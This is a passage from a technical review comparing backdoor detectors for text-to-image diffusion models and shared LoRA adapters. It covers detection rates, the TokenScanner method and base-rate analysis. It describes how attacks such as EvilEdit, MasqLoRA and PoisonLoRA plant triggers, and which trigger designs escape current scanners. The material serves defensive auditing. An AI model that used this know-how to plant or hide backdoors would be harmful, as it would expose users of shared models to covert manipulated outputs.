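*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), like UFID, needs only the images. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists those in the picture. Any mismatch, such as an unrequested cat or a missing dog, is suspicious. But image generators often add or omit things, so the method then tests whether the mismatch persists. It removes some correctly drawn objects, such as an umbrella, from the prompt and generates new pictures. If the cat still appears every time, BlackMirror flags the prompt. Without this second stage, it flagged 93% of ordinary prompts on average.

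### Results on EvilEdit and personalisation

The table compares these detectors on two of the light methods. The false-alarm rates for Xu and colleagues' tests are estimates calculated from their precision figures, which is possible because they used equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts.

| Detector | Tested by | EvilEdit, detected | EvilEdit, false alarms | Personalisation, detected | Personalisation, false alarms |
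|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Xu and colleagues | 33% | 37% | 15% | 28% |
| T2IShield | Li, Xu and colleagues | 43% | 73% | 63% | 67% |
| UFID | Xu and colleagues | 3% | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| UFID | Li, Xu and colleagues | 67% | 38% | 74% | 52% |
| GrainPS | Xu and colleagues | 91% | 17% | 87% | 9% |
| GrainPS | Liu and Zhang | 20% | 10% | 38% | 10% |
| NaviT2I | Li, Xu and colleagues | 62% | 18% | 92% | 8% |
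| NaviT2I | Liu and Zhang | 32% | 10% | 100% | 11% |
| BlackMirror | Li, Xu and colleagues | 86% | 10% | 96% | 0% |

T2IShield is useless against these two attacks, since it flagged ordinary prompts at least as often as triggered ones in every test in the table. To locate the trigger, it repeatedly halves the prompt and keeps the half that still gives the same picture. This method also failed completely on EvilEdit. A later detector, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), tracks how the attention changes during denoising. In Liu and Zhang's test, its two versions caught only 26% to 30% of triggered prompts for these attacks.

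NaviT2I is reliable against personalisation but much weaker against EvilEdit. Zhai and colleagues themselves measured AUCs of 99.8% and 85.5%, respectively, but they included triggered prompts only if the backdoor worked on them. Liu and Zhang don't mention such a filter, and without one, a triggered prompt that produces a normal image counts as a missed detection. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

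The fall in GrainPS's detection rate for EvilEdit, from 91% to 20%, is harder to explain. GrainPS's signal is exactly the change that EvilEdit makes, so it should detect the attack well. Xu and colleagues averaged over six backdoored models with different triggers and targets, and Liu and Zhang set the threshold separately for each attack, but neither difference clearly explains so large a gap.

BlackMirror has the best balance of detection and false alarms in the table, but the table includes no other team's results. The paper's text puts its false alarm rate for object-replacing attacks below 5%, whereas its results give 10.3% for EvilEdit and 14.3% for BadT2I. The EvilEdit figure matches three errors in 29 ordinary prompts, so the test may have been quite small. The method also depends on a vision-language model recognising everything in the picture.

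Backdoors in adapters can be even harder to detect. In Liu and Zhang's test, NaviT2I detected 95% of triggered prompts for MasqLoRA's style backdoor and 52% for its object backdoor. For PoisonLoRA with an ordinary keyword, it detected 4%, below its false-alarm rate of 8%.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) presents a method that learns how images normally develop from one denoising step to the next and flags prompts whose images develop differently. The method therefore doesn't depend on the signature of a particular attack.

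A false-alarm rate of 10% is a serious drawback for any of these methods. A website that refused one in ten ordinary requests would soon lose its users, so an alarm would have to trigger a further check instead of a refusal.

### Comparing "car" with "cool car"

Lyu and colleagues argue that prompt-level detectors are impractical for auditing adapters, because the auditor would have to run a huge number of prompts to find the trigger. They propose a probe that doesn't require generating images. The auditor measures how similar the model's representations are for pairs such as "car" and "cool car", first in the base model and then with the adapter loaded. A benign car adapter should change the similarity only a little. With a MasqLoRA adapter, the similarity fell sharply for the trigger word in both the text encoder and the denoiser.

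This is expected, because MasqLoRA's contrastive loss directly pushes "cool car" away from "car". The published evidence is a single comparison of a backdoored adapter with a benign one, with no threshold or detection rate. The auditor also has to guess which words to pair. Lyu and colleagues suggest common words near the adapter's own subject, which wouldn't include a secret code.

### Why a repeated trigger leaves a mark

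TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang introduced in September 2026, tests every token in the tokenizer's vocabulary instead of guessing. It relies on a pattern they call trigger exposure amplification, in which the finished adapter tends to respond more strongly to the trigger when more training captions contain it.

Consider an adapter's correction $\Delta W$ to a key or value matrix. When training example $i$ contains the trigger, the trigger's embedding in that caption is $h_i=\bar h+\epsilon_i$, where $\bar h$ is the part that stays the same in every caption and $\epsilon_i$ depends on the surrounding words. If $\delta_i$ is the error signal at the layer's output, the example contributes $-\eta\,\delta_i h_i^T$ to the correction, with $\eta$ as the learning rate. Over $n$ captions with the trigger, the contributions add up to

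$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)\bar h^{T}$$

because the shared part builds up while the varying parts largely cancel. The adapter's response to any token with embedding $h(w)$ is then

$$\Delta W\,h(w) \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)\,\big(\bar h\cdot h(w)\big)$$

The trigger produces the largest response. As with EvilEdit's rank-one edit, other tokens produce responses in proportion to their similarity to the trigger, so tokens close to it can also activate the backdoor.

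However, this derivation also applies to benign adapters. An adapter trained to draw a certain car also has a word that appears in most of its captions, and it should respond strongly to that word. A strong response to one token therefore isn't enough to show that an adapter has a backdoor, so TokenScanner compares each adapter with benign ones.

### From token scores to a verdict

TokenScanner inserts each token into four short templates, such as "a photo of" and "a landscape containing". For the denoiser, it multiplies the size of the adapter's change to the token's key by the size of the change to its value, then takes the median across templates and layers:

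$$S_{\text{UNet}}(w) = \mathrm{median}\big(\lVert \Delta W_K\,h(w)\rVert_2\,\lVert \Delta W_V\,h(w)\rVert_2\big)$$

For the text encoder, the score is how far the adapter moves the token's embedding. Scoring bare tokens, without the templates, reduced the detection rate from 96.6% to 58.6%.

TokenScanner then reduces tens of thousands of token scores to one number for the adapter. For the denoiser, it divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the 20 highest. If all 20 are equal, the ratio is 0.25. If the top five are each ten times as large as each of the other 15, it is 50/65, or 0.77. A high ratio means that the adapter responds to a few tokens far more than to the rest. For the text encoder, TokenScanner uses the highest token score.

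Using the highest score for the denoiser as well would have caught slightly more backdoors. But raw scores grow with the amount of training data, so a clean adapter trained on many pictures could be mistaken for a backdoored one. The ratio is less sensitive to the amount of training data.

To set the threshold, Liu and Zhang scored 200 benign reference adapters, 140 public and 60 their own. TokenScanner ranks a new adapter against the references that modify the same parts of the model. If an adapter changes both the denoiser and the text encoder, TokenScanner uses the higher of its two ranks. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the references' results, so about one benign adapter in ten should exceed it.

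Scanning does not require generating images. It takes about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the denoiser and 3.4 seconds when the text encoder is included, excluding model loading time. Even at the slower speed, scanning 10,000 adapters would take under ten hours.

### How well TokenScanner works

Liu and Zhang trained 840 backdoored adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 120 for each of seven backdoor types, and downloaded 840 popular public adapters for comparison. TokenScanner flagged 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and 10.95% of the public ones. The trigger, or a piece of it, was the highest-ranked token in 89.4% of the backdoored adapters and among the top five in 99.4%.

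| Backdoor | Detected | Trigger ranked first | Trigger in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, style | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, ordinary keyword | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling, attribute | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

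All 29 adapters that the detector missed came from two attacks, 24 from VillanDiffusion and five from the keyword version of PoisonLoRA. The detector usually ranked the trigger high even in VillanDiffusion adapters, so it is weaker at classifying whole adapters than at finding triggers.

For comparison, Liu and Zhang tested GrainPS and NaviT2I with an unfair advantage, a prompt containing the real trigger. GrainPS still detected only 59.9% of the backdoored adapters and NaviT2I 73.1%, and both had more false alarms than TokenScanner.

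Liu and Zhang tested whether their training settings could explain the differences between the backdoored adapters and the public ones. They trained benign adapters with the same settings for six of the seven backdoored types, and TokenScanner flagged none of them. The seventh type edits existing adapters directly and has no equivalent benign training.

Another version checks prompts. For a complete model, it subtracts the weights of the clean base model and treats the difference like an adapter's correction. It then scores each word in the prompt. Across 15 attack settings, it caught 95.9% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate of 3.65%. Detection rates were between 99.6% and 100% for EvilEdit, personalisation and SemBD. They were lowest for MasqLoRA, at 69.0% for objects and 75.6% for styles, because the adapter's advertised word also causes a strong response, which makes the trigger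 stand out less. This version needs the exact clean model from which the altered one was made.

### When backdoors are rare

Half of the adapters in the main test had a backdoor, but the share on a real platform is presumably much smaller. Suppose that one adapter in 1,000 has one. Among 100,000 adapters, TokenScanner would correctly flag about 97 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 10,939 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged adapter has a backdoor is therefore

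$$\frac{0.9655\times 0.001}{0.9655\times 0.001+0.1095\times 0.999}\approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99% of alarms would be false. A stricter threshold, at the 95th percentile, lowers the detection rate to 84.3% and the false-alarm rate to 5.2%, but still only 1.6% of flagged adapters would have a backdoor.

A pass is much more informative. Under the same assumption, an adapter that TokenScanner doesn't flag has about a one in 26,000 chance of containing a backdoor of the kinds tested, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan.

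The list of likely triggers also makes false alarms easier to rule out. An auditor could generate ten pictures for each of the top five tokens, or 50 per flagged adapter, and look for content unrelated to the adapter's purpose. The 11,000 flagged adapters in this example would require about 550,000 pictures, which is feasible for a large platform but not for a volunteer.

### What TokenScanner does not cover

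Liu and Zhang also tried TokenScanner on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two models with a transformer instead of a U-Net. They used two secret codes and two look-alike letters as triggers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, detection was perfect for all but one of the codes. That code had more than 900 affected neighbours, so the top five tokens no longer stood out from the top 20. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored perfect detection, but they made this change after seeing the failure. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance which setting will work.

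The method needs the adapter's weights, the base model and a set of benign adapters that change the same parts. It also assumes that the trigger is text, so it doesn't cover *LoRango*, whose trigger is a second adapter. A trigger that combines common words might also be hard for the file scan to detect, because the scan tests one token at a time. The prompt-checking version caught SemBD, whose trigger is a described event, but only after somebody entered the triggered prompt.

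### Files on public platforms

Researchers made the backdoored models and adapters in all these tests, so the results don't show how common backdoors are among shared files. Lyu and colleagues write that the main sharing communities generally don't audit adapters for backdoors. Chen and colleagues, who developed PoisonLoRA, reported their findings to the affected platforms.

The 92 public adapters that TokenScanner flagged would be a good place to look for real backdoors. Liu and Zhang count them all as false alarms, but they don't describe any check that the public adapters were clean. Testing the five highest-ranked tokens of each would mean trying only 460 words. If one of those words made an adapter produce something unrelated to its advertised purpose, that would be direct evidence of a hidden association in an adapter people already use, and the false-alarm rate would be slightly lower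 than reported.
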